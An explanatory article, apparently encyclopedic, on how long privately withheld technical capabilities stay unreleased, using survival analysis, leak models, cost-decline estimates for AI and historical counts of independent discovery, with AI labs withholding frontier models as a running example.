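# How long privately withheld technical capabilities stay unreleased

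## What counts as withholding, and how its length is measured

Withholding means having a working capability and choosing not to make it available to others, or obeying an order not to. A company, laboratory or government with a working technology that no one else has usually sells or publishes it fairly soon, but some keep it secret or give access to only a few chosen users. In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic openly withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, the long test report that accompanies a model, Anthropic gave the model's large jump in capabilities as the reason for not making it generally available.

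How long a capability stays withheld matters to a firm counting on its lead, to a government guarding a weapon design, and to anyone who hopes to use the time to prepare for a dangerous technology. The length depends a good deal on why the holder withholds the capability, and even more on which dates one chooses as the start and end of the withholding.

### Four reasons for holding back

Firms sometimes shelve an invention they could develop and sell, because the market looks too small or because the new product would compete with an old one. Shelving does not require secrecy. According to Snopes, which checked a popular claim that Eastman Kodak hid the digital camera from the public, Kodak engineer Steve Sasson built a portable one in 1975, the company received a patent on it in 1978, and its first publicly available digital camera came out in 1991. Anyone could read the patent for thirteen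 of those sixteen years. A patent owner can stop others from using an invention and has no obligation to use it. The US Supreme Court confirmed this in 1908 in a dispute over a paper-bag machine, though the summary of the case in U.S. Reports leaves open an exception where the public interest is at stake.

A firm that keeps a capability as a trade secret uses it, and may sell what it produces, but outsiders do not learn how it works. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) classes information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Theft, bribery and espionage are improper means. Taking a product apart and working the method out independently are both lawful, so the holder has no claim against a rival who discovers the secret in either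 way. A trade secret therefore has no legal term, and may last a week or a century.

Government classification can keep a capability secret even when the person who has it wants to release it. The U.S. Code's *§ 181. Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* describes how this happens with patent applications. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks that disclosure might harm national security, the commissioner shows the application to the defense agencies. If an agency head agrees, the commissioner issues a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor to disclose the application. The order lasts at most a year, but the commissioner renews it a year at a time for as long as the agency finds that the national interest requires it. In wartime, an order stays in force until a year after hostilities end.

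Some holders withhold a capability because they fear what other people would do with it, or what it might do itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Unlike a firm with a trade secret, such a holder often announces that the capability exists, and often grants partial access to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and says that over 40 other organizations received access for defensive work. Those organizations could use the model only through services that Anthropic could switch off, so it would be odd to count them as having caught up.

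Real cases mix these motives. Kodak's marketing staff told Sasson that a digital camera would reduce film sales. But the 1975 prototype was also the size of a toaster, took 23 seconds to record a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, and needed a television to show it. Kodak kept it off the market both to protect film sales and because it wasn't ready, and the dates alone don't show how much of the sixteen-year delay was due to each.

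### Where the clock starts and stops

In *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction to the statistics of waiting times for cancer researchers, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) insist that a study state what event it is timing and when observation starts and finishes. They had remissions and relapses in mind, but the advice matters more for secrets, because the possible start dates are years apart, and so are the possible end dates.

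A withholding period can be measured from when somebody has the idea, when the first version works, or when the holder announces it. The period can end at the first match, which is when a second actor can do the same thing, whether or not the public knows. It can also end at general availability, when anyone with ordinary means can obtain the capability, or when the holder itself releases something.

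Suppose a hypothetical firm has a cheap new process for making an industrial enzyme. One of its chemists writes down the idea in 2010. The process first works in 2013, and the firm says nothing. In 2017 a competitor abroad gets the same process working and also says nothing. The first firm announces its process in 2019 and licenses it to a few large customers in 2020. By 2022 any small workshop can buy the equipment.

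| Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Idea (2010) | General availability (2022) | 12 years |
| Working version (2013) | First match (2017) | 4 years |
| Announcement (2019) | Holder's own release (2020) | 1 year |

A historian of technology might well report the twelve years, and a journalist the one. The four years are the exclusive period, the time from the first working version to the first match, which is the length that matters for most questions about advantage or safety. It is also the hardest to observe. In 2017 nobody outside the competitor's laboratory knows that it has matched the firm, and the firm may believe it is still ahead until 2020 or later. Dating the match from public news makes the exclusive period too long, while counting from the announcement, because no earlier date is on record, makes it too short.

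The exclusive period ended in 2017 however the competitor got the result, even if it hired the chemist or stole the notebooks. The case counts as independent rediscovery only if the competitor reached the result without learning it from the firm.

The length of a delay also depends on how the capability is defined. Kodak could take a photograph without film in 1975, but Sasson guessed at the time that matching the quality of film would take another 15 to 20 years. In a mathematical model of AI release, Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, measures the delay until an actor can first use an "adequate substitute" for a specified capability. A rival's model may be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided. Commey measures the delay separately for each group of actors, since a state agency and a volunteer software maintainer will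 not find a substitute on the same day. An actor may also obtain a substitute before being able to use it, for example by downloading a model without having the computers to run it.

A holder's own release can be misleading in the same way. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that on June 9, 2026, Anthropic put the model underlying its new Mythos 5 on general sale as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that hand risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Anyone could now buy a Mythos-class model, but by design, ordinary customers still could not use the hacking ability that had worried Anthropic.

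### The chance that a secret ends this year

Once someone has chosen how to measure a secret's length and timed a number of secrets, the natural way to describe the result is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a secret ends, given that it has lasted so far. If the hazard is a constant 10 percent a year, then out of 100 secrets, 90 remain after one year, 81 after two and about 73 after three. The share still secret after *t* years is 0.9 to the power *t*, so the median, the point at which half have ended, is ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 years.

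If ten percent of the remaining secrets come out each year, 35 of the original 100 are still intact after ten years and 12 after twenty. The mean time a secret lasts, about nine and a half years, is longer than the median because a few long-lived secrets raise it. Clark and colleagues give this kind of skew as the reason analysts of survival times seldom report the mean.

Modelers usually write the hazard as a continuous rate, λ, so that the share surviving to time *t* is e^(−λ*t*), the mean is 1/λ and the median is about 0.69/λ. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. At a rate of 0.95, the chance of ending within a year is 61 percent, not 95 percent. These rates are assumptions Commey chose to show how the model behaves, not measurements.

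If the hazard is constant, a secret that has lasted thirty years is exactly as likely to end within the next year as one that began yesterday. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but is often wrong. Clark and colleagues show hazards that rise with time, that fall, and that rise and then fall. Among the 825 ovarian cancer patients in one of their examples, the risk of death was high in the first year after diagnosis and lower afterwards.

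The hazard for a group of secrets could easily fall over time even if no single secret becomes safer. If half of them are easy to match and end at 30 percent a year, while the other half are hard to match and end at 2 percent, then 16 percent of the group ends in the first year. After ten years nearly all the easy ones have ended, and the hazard for the remaining secrets is about 3 percent. An old secret's long survival is therefore some evidence that it was hard to match from the start, but little evidence of how long a new secret will last. The causes of these rates, such as leaks, rivals and falling costs, need a separate model.

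### Secrets missing from the record

When a capability is still being withheld, we know only the minimum time it will have stayed unreleased, which statisticians call censoring. For example, Mills (2026) reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that people there were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

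The standard way to estimate how long secrets last when some are still being kept is the Kaplan–Meier method. It counts each secret among those at risk of ending for as long as it is known to be intact, and drops it from the count after that. Suppose that three secrets ended after 2, 4 and 6 years, and that two more are still being kept after 5 and 10. The Kaplan–Meier median is 6 years. Leaving out the two unfinished cases gives a median of 4 years, and treating them as if they ended today gives 5, both of which are too short.

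Clark and colleagues explain that the method works only if the cases researchers lose track of are as likely to end later as the ones they can still follow. Secrecy orders probably come close to meeting this condition, since someone has to renew them every year and the Patent Office knows they exist. The condition looks doubtful for trade secrets, because the ones researchers lose track of may well have the most careful owners.

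Secrets that nobody outside has heard of are a worse problem, because they do not appear in the data even as unfinished cases. This is a form of selection bias, the distortion that arises when only some cases can be observed, in this case the secrets that came out. A historian who collects revealed secrets at the end of 2026 can include one that began ten years earlier only if it lasted less than ten years, and one that began two years earlier only if it lasted less than two. If secrets begin at a steady pace over twenty years, and each one still kept has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, the true median length is 6.6 years. The median among those revealed by the end of the twenty years is only about 3.6.

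Epidemiologists know this problem well, because early in an epidemic they see only the patients whose illness has already run its course. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an early estimate of the time from COVID-19 infection to symptoms of 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 days with one. The paper adds that when an epidemic is growing fast and the delays are long, the uncorrected mean can be too low by as much as half. A field in which the number of secrets is growing fast would have the same problem, since most of its secrets would be too recent to have been kept for long.

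Corrections exist, but they cannot recover what lies beyond the period of observation. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, show that without outside information or an assumed curve, such data cannot determine the share of longer cases, which could be anything from almost none to almost all. Finding a curve that fits the observed cases perfectly does not solve the problem, because the curve has been tested only on the short ones. They warn in particular about populations in which a minority of cases lasts far longer than the rest. Secrets could well be such a population. A record of revealed secrets can show how quickly those secrets came out, but not how many others never will.

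Studies that count rediscoveries also miss capabilities that nobody else tried to build. Technologies can go unbuilt for a long time until someone takes an interest. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, mentions Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which Babbage conceived in the 1820s and engineers had mostly built by 1991, although workshops in Babbage's day could probably have built it. If somebody had built one privately in 1830, the exclusive period might have been extremely long, even without any effort to keep it secret. Leaving out such cases makes the typical exclusive period across all capabilities look shorter than it is. They should still be left out when estimating the period for a capability that several well-funded groups are pursuing, because including them would make the estimate too long.

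Some biases make estimates of how long secrets last too long rather than too short. People rarely record a secret that a rival matches within weeks, but they write books about one that lasted forty years. Counting the secrets in force on a given day also overrepresents the long-lasting ones. If ten secrets that will last one year and ten that will last ten years begin every year, about ten of the shorter ones and a hundred of the longer ones are in force at any time.

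All this affects the choice of a base rate, meaning how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of comparable past cases. If the question is how long an AI company will stay ahead of competitors who know what it has and are working on the same thing, the useful past cases are ones where others were trying to match the capability and somebody recorded when the first of them did, rather than when the press release came out. An average over all "withheld inventions", including the enzyme process, Kodak's camera and a classified patent application, would be of little use for that question.

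## How a secret capability ends: leaks, rivals and falling costs

A rival can work out a secret capability for itself, an insider can leak it, a spy can steal it, a customer can reconstruct it from what the product does, or the holder can release it. Each route has its own hazard rate. If progress along one route doesn't affect the others, the total hazard rate is the sum of these rates.

The rates add because a secret survives only if it survives every route. With two routes, the chance of surviving to time *t* is e^(−λ₁*t*) × e^(−λ₂*t*), which equals e^(−(λ₁+λ₂)*t*), and each further route adds its own rate to the sum. Yearly percentages don't add this way. Two routes that each have a 50 percent chance of ending a secret within a year have a 75 percent chance between them, not 100.

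Here are some invented rates for a firm with a valuable process:

| Route | Rate per year | Average wait if this were the only route |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | 0.50 | 2 years |
| Copying from outputs | 0.20 | 5 years |
| Leak | 0.05 | 20 years |
| Theft | 0.04 | 25 years |
| Voluntary release | 0.01 | 100 years |
| All routes together | 0.80 | 1.25 years |

Rediscovery accounts for 0.50 of the total rate of 0.80, so it ends about five in eight of these secrets. If the firm could prevent all leaks and theft, the average wait would rise from 1.25 years to 1.41, or by about two months. Halving the rate of rediscovery would add nearly seven months. Heavy spending on security may therefore gain a holder little extra time if rivals are close to finding the capability themselves.

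### Several rivals

Suppose *K* rivals are working on the same problem, each with the same rate λ of solving it. Their rates add up to *K*λ, so the expected time to the first match is 1/(*K*λ). If one rival alone would need six years on average, the first of three rivals would succeed after two years on average, and the first of six after one. The holder's exclusive period ends when the first rival succeeds, so having more rivals shortens it even if none of them works faster.

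Real rivals are seldom independent. They hire from the same universities, buy from the same suppliers and read the same papers, so they tend to get stuck or succeed at the same time. Suppose all six rivals need a machine that its only manufacturer will start selling in two years. The expected wait is then three years rather than one, and doubling the number of rivals shortens it only to two and a half years.

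Shared training can also make rediscovery likely. The mathematician Norbert Wiener describes a wartime case in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950. An integral equation he had helped to solve turned up in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects. Secrecy kept the projects apart, so each had to find the result for itself, losing six months to a year and probably more. Wiener had known that the equation was bound to arise in one of the other two projects.

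Rivals also learn from one another. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists gossip among researchers, moves between employers and reconstruction from public information as ways ideas travel between AI laboratories. Counting every company in the field as a separate rival will therefore usually make *K* too large.

### The more people know, the sooner it leaks

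*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives the best-known formula for leaks. Grimes used it to estimate how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed hidden. The model assumes that each of the *N* people who know a secret has a small chance *p* of revealing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that nobody reveals it in a given year is (1−*p*)^*N*. The hazard rate is then φ = 1 − (1−*p*)^*N*, and the chance of exposure by time *t* is 1 − e^(−φ*t*). When φ is small, it is roughly *N* times *p*, so doubling the number of people roughly doubles the risk.

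Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out: PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance program; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left men with syphilis untreated after penicillin became available; and the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic tests. Grimes assumed that each secret had reached at least a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved for *p*.

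| Case | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | *p*, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The headcounts are rough. The 30,000 for PRISM is the agency's entire staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the program. Grimes deliberately chose high numbers, which lower *p* and make secrets look easier to keep. All three cases are conspiracies that were exposed, and Grimes concedes that this selection bias could make *p* too high, but argues that the high headcounts probably outweigh it. That may be right, but nobody can check it without knowing which secrets never came out.

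The paper also contained a mathematical error. Grimes modelled a secret whose keepers gradually die, and found that the chance of exposure would rise for some decades and then fall. Three days after publication, a reader posting on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that the chance that a secret has already been exposed cannot fall, just as dead patients cannot come back to life. The formula had applied the hazard at the end of the period to the whole period. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaces φ*t* with the integral of φ over time, which adds up the risk year by year. The main results stand, because they assume that the number of people stays constant. Another reader in the same thread raised an objection that is harder to fix, arguing that no general value of *p* could come from three cases, one of which gives a figure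 more than fifty times the others.

The model also works poorly for very large groups. Because φ is a yearly probability, it cannot exceed 1 however many people know the secret, so the modelled chance of exposure takes at least three years to reach 95 percent. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, switched to weekly steps with nearly the same risk per person. With weekly steps, a secret shared by about 890,000 drug company employees reaches a 50 percent chance of exposure in 11 weeks, compared with about 37 weeks in the yearly version. The choice of step makes little difference when φ is well below 1.

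In a more ordinary case, 200 people at a laboratory know how a process works. The chance of a leak within ten years is under 1 percent at the lowest *p* and 38 percent at the highest. If 2,000 people know, the figures become 8 and 98 percent. These ranges are so wide that the model is of little use for predicting when a particular laboratory's secret will leak. The model does give a reason to limit how many people know, since telling a tenth as many cuts the leak rate by roughly a factor of ten at either value of *p*.

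Exposure in Grimes's sense also differs from a first match. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosure of PRISM did not give the public the ability to tap fiber-optic cables, while an engineer who moves to a competitor may hand over a working method without any news coverage. φ is the rate at which the world finds out that something exists, and rivals could obtain the method at a higher or lower rate. Grimes's model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, which has to be added as a separate route.

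### When the capability gets cheaper

A rival may know how to build something but be unable to pay for it. Suppose a leader has just spent its whole budget to reach a capability, a follower has 1/*B* of that budget, and the cost of reaching the capability falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years the cost has fallen by a factor of *g*^*t*, so the follower can afford it once *g*^*t* = *B*. The lag is therefore ln *B* / ln *g* years.

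With *B* = 10 and *g* = 3, the follower waits about 2.1 years. With a hundredth of the leader's budget, it waits 4.2 years, only twice as long, because the wait is proportional to the logarithm of the budget gap. A tenfold gap is realistic in AI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how falling costs affect leaders and followers. As computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less each year (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). As an example of the access effect, the cost of training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, falling by a factor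 of nearly four each year.

In one thought experiment, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual all start out unable to reach some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, X becomes affordable first to the large investor, then to the company and later to the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to something better. A developer can thus stay in the lead indefinitely without keeping any particular capability to itself for long. If X is dangerous, the developer's lead does little to reduce the risk unless its newer models can defend against X.

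The formula's accuracy depends on the value of *g*, and estimates for AI vary widely. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) describes the standard figure of about 3 as based on data from 2012 to 2023 and on pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10 for all training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds yearly reductions in training computation from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median around 10, but calls the method "quite unreliable".

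Scher's own estimate applies most directly to followers. For each level of test performance, Scher measured how fast the least training computation any model had used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold, but the results for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. One commenter took this spread as a sign that the method does not work, and added that developers may have tuned later models to the tests. Scher's overall guess for the coming year was a 20-fold decline, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

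| Yearly fall in cost (*g*) | Lag with a tenth of the budget | Lag with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end for both Epoch AI and Scher) | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 (older standard figure) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20 (Scher's best guess) | 9 months | 18 months |

The higher values of *g* are probably too high for a capability that is withheld, because followers in Scher's data could often use the leader's released models. For example, they could train their own models on the leader's outputs, which is loosely called distillation. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this can cut the computation a follower needs several-fold, and notes that a leader can make distillation harder by keeping its strongest models to itself or to selected customers.

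Small followers may also gain less from new algorithms than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's small experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at one scale to 26-fold at thirty times that scale. Applying these results to the largest models means extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude, so the size of the effect there is quite uncertain.

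Cheaper chips and larger budgets also shorten the lag. The estimates of *g* above cover algorithms and data but not chips, and Epoch AI finds that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), higher spending and better chips together have increased the computation used to train leading models fivefold a year since 2020. If a follower's computation grows just as fast, so that the follower always has a tenth of the leader's, the lag is ln *B* / (ln *g* + ln 5). At *g* = 3 that is 10 months instead of 2.1 years, and at *g* = 10 it is 7 months. Both are longer than the gap Epoch AI has measured since January 2026, with the best models that anyone can download trailing the best closed ones by four months.

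The budget ratio *B* should compare the follower's budget with the cost of the capability, which may be much less than the leader could spend. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computation of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from the same year. If a capability is that cheap, many followers can pay for it on the first day and lack only the method. A thief who steals a finished model pays only to run it, not to train it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given test score has dropped five- to tenfold a year.

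### Knowing that it can be done

Wiener thought the one secret about the atomic bomb that might have been kept was that it was possible, and the United States revealed that by using the bomb. He believed that once scientists know a problem has an answer, they are already "some fifty per cent" of the way to finding it. Although the figure is only an impression, the reasoning is sound.

A company that could spend $30 million to build something worth $100 million will stay out if it puts the chance of success at one in five, because the expected return of $20 million is less than the cost. When a competitor announces a working version, success looks nearly certain and the project is clearly worth starting. Other companies reach the same conclusion, so the number of rivals, *K*, goes up. Each company's rate also goes up, because its engineers stop wondering whether a failed attempt means the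 idea is wrong. If an announcement raises the number of rivals from two to five and each one's rate from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, the expected time to the first match drops from five years to eight months.

Epoch AI compares the effect of learning that a capability exists to the four-minute mile, and gives two cases from AI. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering, several other laboratories had their own within months, some trained with several times less computation. Neither case isolates the effect of the news, because researchers had some published information about AlphaFold 2, and anyone could question o1 and study its answers. It is unknown how much an announcement alone would have sped up rivals.

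A firm with an ordinary trade secret can avoid alerting rivals by keeping quiet. A developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous often has good reasons to speak, such as warning the people who will have to defend against it, but it then also tells rivals that the capability is within reach. A leak of the kind modeled by Grimes can reveal this too, even if it contains no technical detail.

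### Why the rate is rarely constant

Most of the formulas above assume a constant hazard, which is often wrong for rediscovery. A rival can't repeat a result until it has the machine, data or money the result requires. The hazard is close to zero before then and may be high afterwards.

In the example of six rivals waiting for a machine, no rival matches the capability for the first two years. The first match then takes another year on average, so the secret lasts three years on average. A constant hazard with the same average would give a 49 percent chance of a match within two years, when the real chance is zero, and a 74 percent chance within four years, when the real chance is 86 percent. A holder who concluded after two quiet years that the secret was safe would be wrong, because the risk of a match starts at that point.

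In AI the missing prerequisite is often scale. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 (2019) and became valuable only with models the size of GPT-4. The idea could have come earlier, but a laboratory without large models could not have found out that it worked. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI industry research firm, describes a similar pattern across the field in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, where a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new method, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next new method.

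The hazard for a mixed group of secrets can still fall with age, even if it rises for each secret in the group.

How long a capability stays secret also depends on how the leader came to be first. If a new chip or a published result had just made the capability possible, rivals have the same prerequisites and the hazard is high from the start. If the leader spent ten times as much as anyone else, most rivals will have to wait for costs to fall, and the lag formula roughly estimates how long the quiet period will last. Even a rival that can afford the capability and knows the exact method still needs time to do the work, and in AI a new training run might take three months.

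## Counts of independent discovery in science and invention

The oldest evidence on how often people rediscover things comes from lists of multiples, which are discoveries that two or more people made independently. Scholars have compiled these lists for about two centuries. A discovery that only one person ever made is called a singleton. Most of the people on the lists published what they found, so the lists mainly show how often scientists repeat open discoveries rather than secret ones.

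### The classic lists

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that were made independently more than once. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, whoever makes it. According to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, most of the repeats came within the same decade.

*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) drew on 264 multiples, or discoveries made independently by more than one person, that the sociologist had studied closely with a colleague, Elinor Barber. Merton had given the main counts two years earlier in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. Of the 264 multiples, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had four or more. The discoveries fell within a single year in about a fifth of the multiples and were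 spread over ten years or more in about a third.

These intervals are the closest thing to a base rate for how long rediscovery takes. The median is between one and ten years. The chance of a repeat seems to fall as time passes. A fifth of the repeats came within a year, and a third took longer than ten years. If the rate were constant, with the same fifth in the first year, only about a tenth would take that long. A mixture of easy and hard discoveries would produce this pattern.

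However, the intervals cover only discoveries that someone else also made independently, so a holder who uses them to forecast when others will match its capability is assuming that someone will.

Merton was willing to assume that singletons, discoveries made only once, are multiples that the first discoverer forestalled, as the historian of science John Hedley Brooke summarizes the argument. On this view, scientists hurry to publish because they expect someone else to make the same discovery, and the others stop once they hear of it. If so, a secret discovery will nearly always be made again in time, because the others keep working. But scientists' haste shows only that they fear rivals, some of whom may not exist. According to *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026), critics object that the idea leaves singletons unexplained and overlooks the particular training and passion that a discoverer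 brings to a problem.

Merton also pointed out that the lists name the people who succeeded, but usually nobody knows how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Without that number, one cannot work out how many searchers it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time.

### Apples and blindfolded men

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price modeled these counts in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). A thousand blindfolded men each reach up at random into a tree with a thousand apples. Some apples end up in one man's hand, some in two or three, and many in none. The number of hands on an apple follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of independent chance events. With an average of one hand per apple, the share of apples with exactly *k* hands is e^(−1)/*k*!.

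| Discoverers | Price's model, per 1,000 apples | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | – |
| One | 368 | – |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | fewer than 1 | 11 |

The model yields 264 multiples per thousand apples, the same as Merton's total, and fits well except in the last row. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a set of summaries of his own papers, that a Poisson curve accounts for almost all the variation in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. A later study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors also favored chance as the main explanation, followed by the spirit of the times.

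If the model is right, fewer discoveries are made several times than only once, and more than a third of possible discoveries are never made. In the model, 264 of the 632 discoveries that are made, or 42 percent, are made more than once. Combining that share with Merton's intervals gives a rough forecast that a new discovery has an 8 percent chance of being repeated within a year and a 28 percent chance within ten.

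The first two rows of the table are the least reliable. The lists contain no singletons, so the model estimates their number by extending a curve fitted only to the multiples. Seaman and colleagues warn of the same problem in epidemic data.

If there were also 20,000 obscure apples besides the thousand, each with an average of only 0.05 hands on it, they would add about 24 multiples, too few to notice in a list of 264, but about 950 singletons. The share of discoveries that someone repeats would then drop from 42 percent to 18. Simonton found the same problem in six computer simulations with different assumptions about how scientists work and communicate. All six produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody makes.

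The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner challenged the pure chance model in 1983. They argued that a discovery makes further repeats less likely, because the news spreads and other people stop looking. Better communication should then shorten the listed intervals between discovery and rediscovery, since slower researchers hear the news before they finish. They reported that these intervals had shortened over the centuries.

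Simonton replied that the effect was too small to matter and that, in three data sets, one discovery instead made another slightly more likely. But if some problems attract far more searchers than others, the counts will make discoveries appear to encourage one another even when news of a discovery prevents some repeats. Merton's list includes eleven cases with six or more discoverers, which suggests that problems do differ in this way.

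The shrinking intervals are also hard to interpret. More people may now work on each problem, which would shorten a secret's exclusive period too. Or news of a discovery may now reach slower searchers before they repeat it, which would not happen with a secret. Some of the shrinkage may come from when the list was compiled, because the most recent discoveries could not yet have been repeated after a long delay.

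### Counting the scooped

Modern researchers have tried to count independent discoveries across a whole field instead of collecting striking cases. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several of these studies and finds much lower rates than the lists suggest.

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians in 1966. Sixty-three percent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, and 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through their current project, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent.

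Hill and Stein (2020) had better data, from structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins. Journals often require them to deposit a finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until the paper comes out. The deposits therefore show when two teams were working on the same protein before either could have read the other's paper. This happened with 2.9 percent of the proteins in their data for 1999 to 2017.

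The design largely establishes whether two teams made the same discovery independently, but it detects only near-ties. It misses a team that would have finished three years later but gave up when it saw the first team's paper. The 2.9 percent is therefore the chance of a match during a short period of confidentiality. That is more useful for thinking about secrets than a lifetime total would be, though nobody knows how the rate would have changed if the confidentiality had lasted ten years.

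Figures from other fields are of the same order or lower. Painter and colleagues identified 3,488 new technical terms that stayed in use in evolutionary medicine, and found that 197 of them, or 5.6 percent, were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Some authors had used their own new term in two papers, so Clancy thinks 2 to 3 percent is more realistic. Bikard searched PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, for pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together, and found 10,927 pairs. That is a tiny share, but the method works only for papers that have several citations and enough citing papers available in full text.

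Clancy then uses these rates to estimate how likely a result would be to stay unpublished if the first team had dropped its project. If a project takes a year and the chance of being scooped stays at 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody else publishes the result within twenty years is 54 to 67 percent. If the project takes two years and the 2 to 3 percent applies to each two-year period, the chance is 74 to 82 percent.

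These are averages over all research, much of which few others care about. Hill and Stein found that papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. In a companion study, they estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone started work on it, and found that the more promising proteins attracted many more teams. The most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that an idea probably has a good chance of independent discovery if people can see in advance that it will be important, but that a second discovery may take a very long time if the idea's importance becomes clear only afterwards.

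### Inventors and the patent office

The legal scholar Mark Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) that two or more teams invented nearly every famous technology independently and at almost the same time. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day. Lemley notes that several of the exceptions were lucky accidents, which makes sense because an inventor who stumbles on something has no rivals aiming for it.

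Patent records suggest a much lower rate of simultaneous invention. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if another person filed first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, which gives a rate of 0.02 percent.

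This rate surely understates reinvention. An interference requires two applicants who are both still pursuing a claim, so the rate excludes inventors who search the records, find an earlier patent and never apply. It also excludes companies that reinvent a process and keep it as a trade secret.

Rejected applications give a higher figure. Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) studied 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Between 2008 and 2017, examiners cited about 14 percent of them when rejecting a new application for lack of novelty. Many of those applicants could narrow their claims and still get a patent. Clancy adjusts for this using data on how applications end, and estimates that at most about 8 percent of patented inventions are reinvented within a decade, or 0.8 percent a year. Clancy puts little weight on this number because some of the rejected applicants may have known about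 the earlier patent and tried to adapt it, while other inventors who could have reinvented something stopped when they found it in the records.

Lemley's "nearly all" and Clancy's 8 percent differ mostly because they count different inventions. Lemley starts from technologies that became famous, while Clancy's figure is based on patents, which cover everything from new engines to small improvements in bottle caps.

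### From published discoveries to withheld ones

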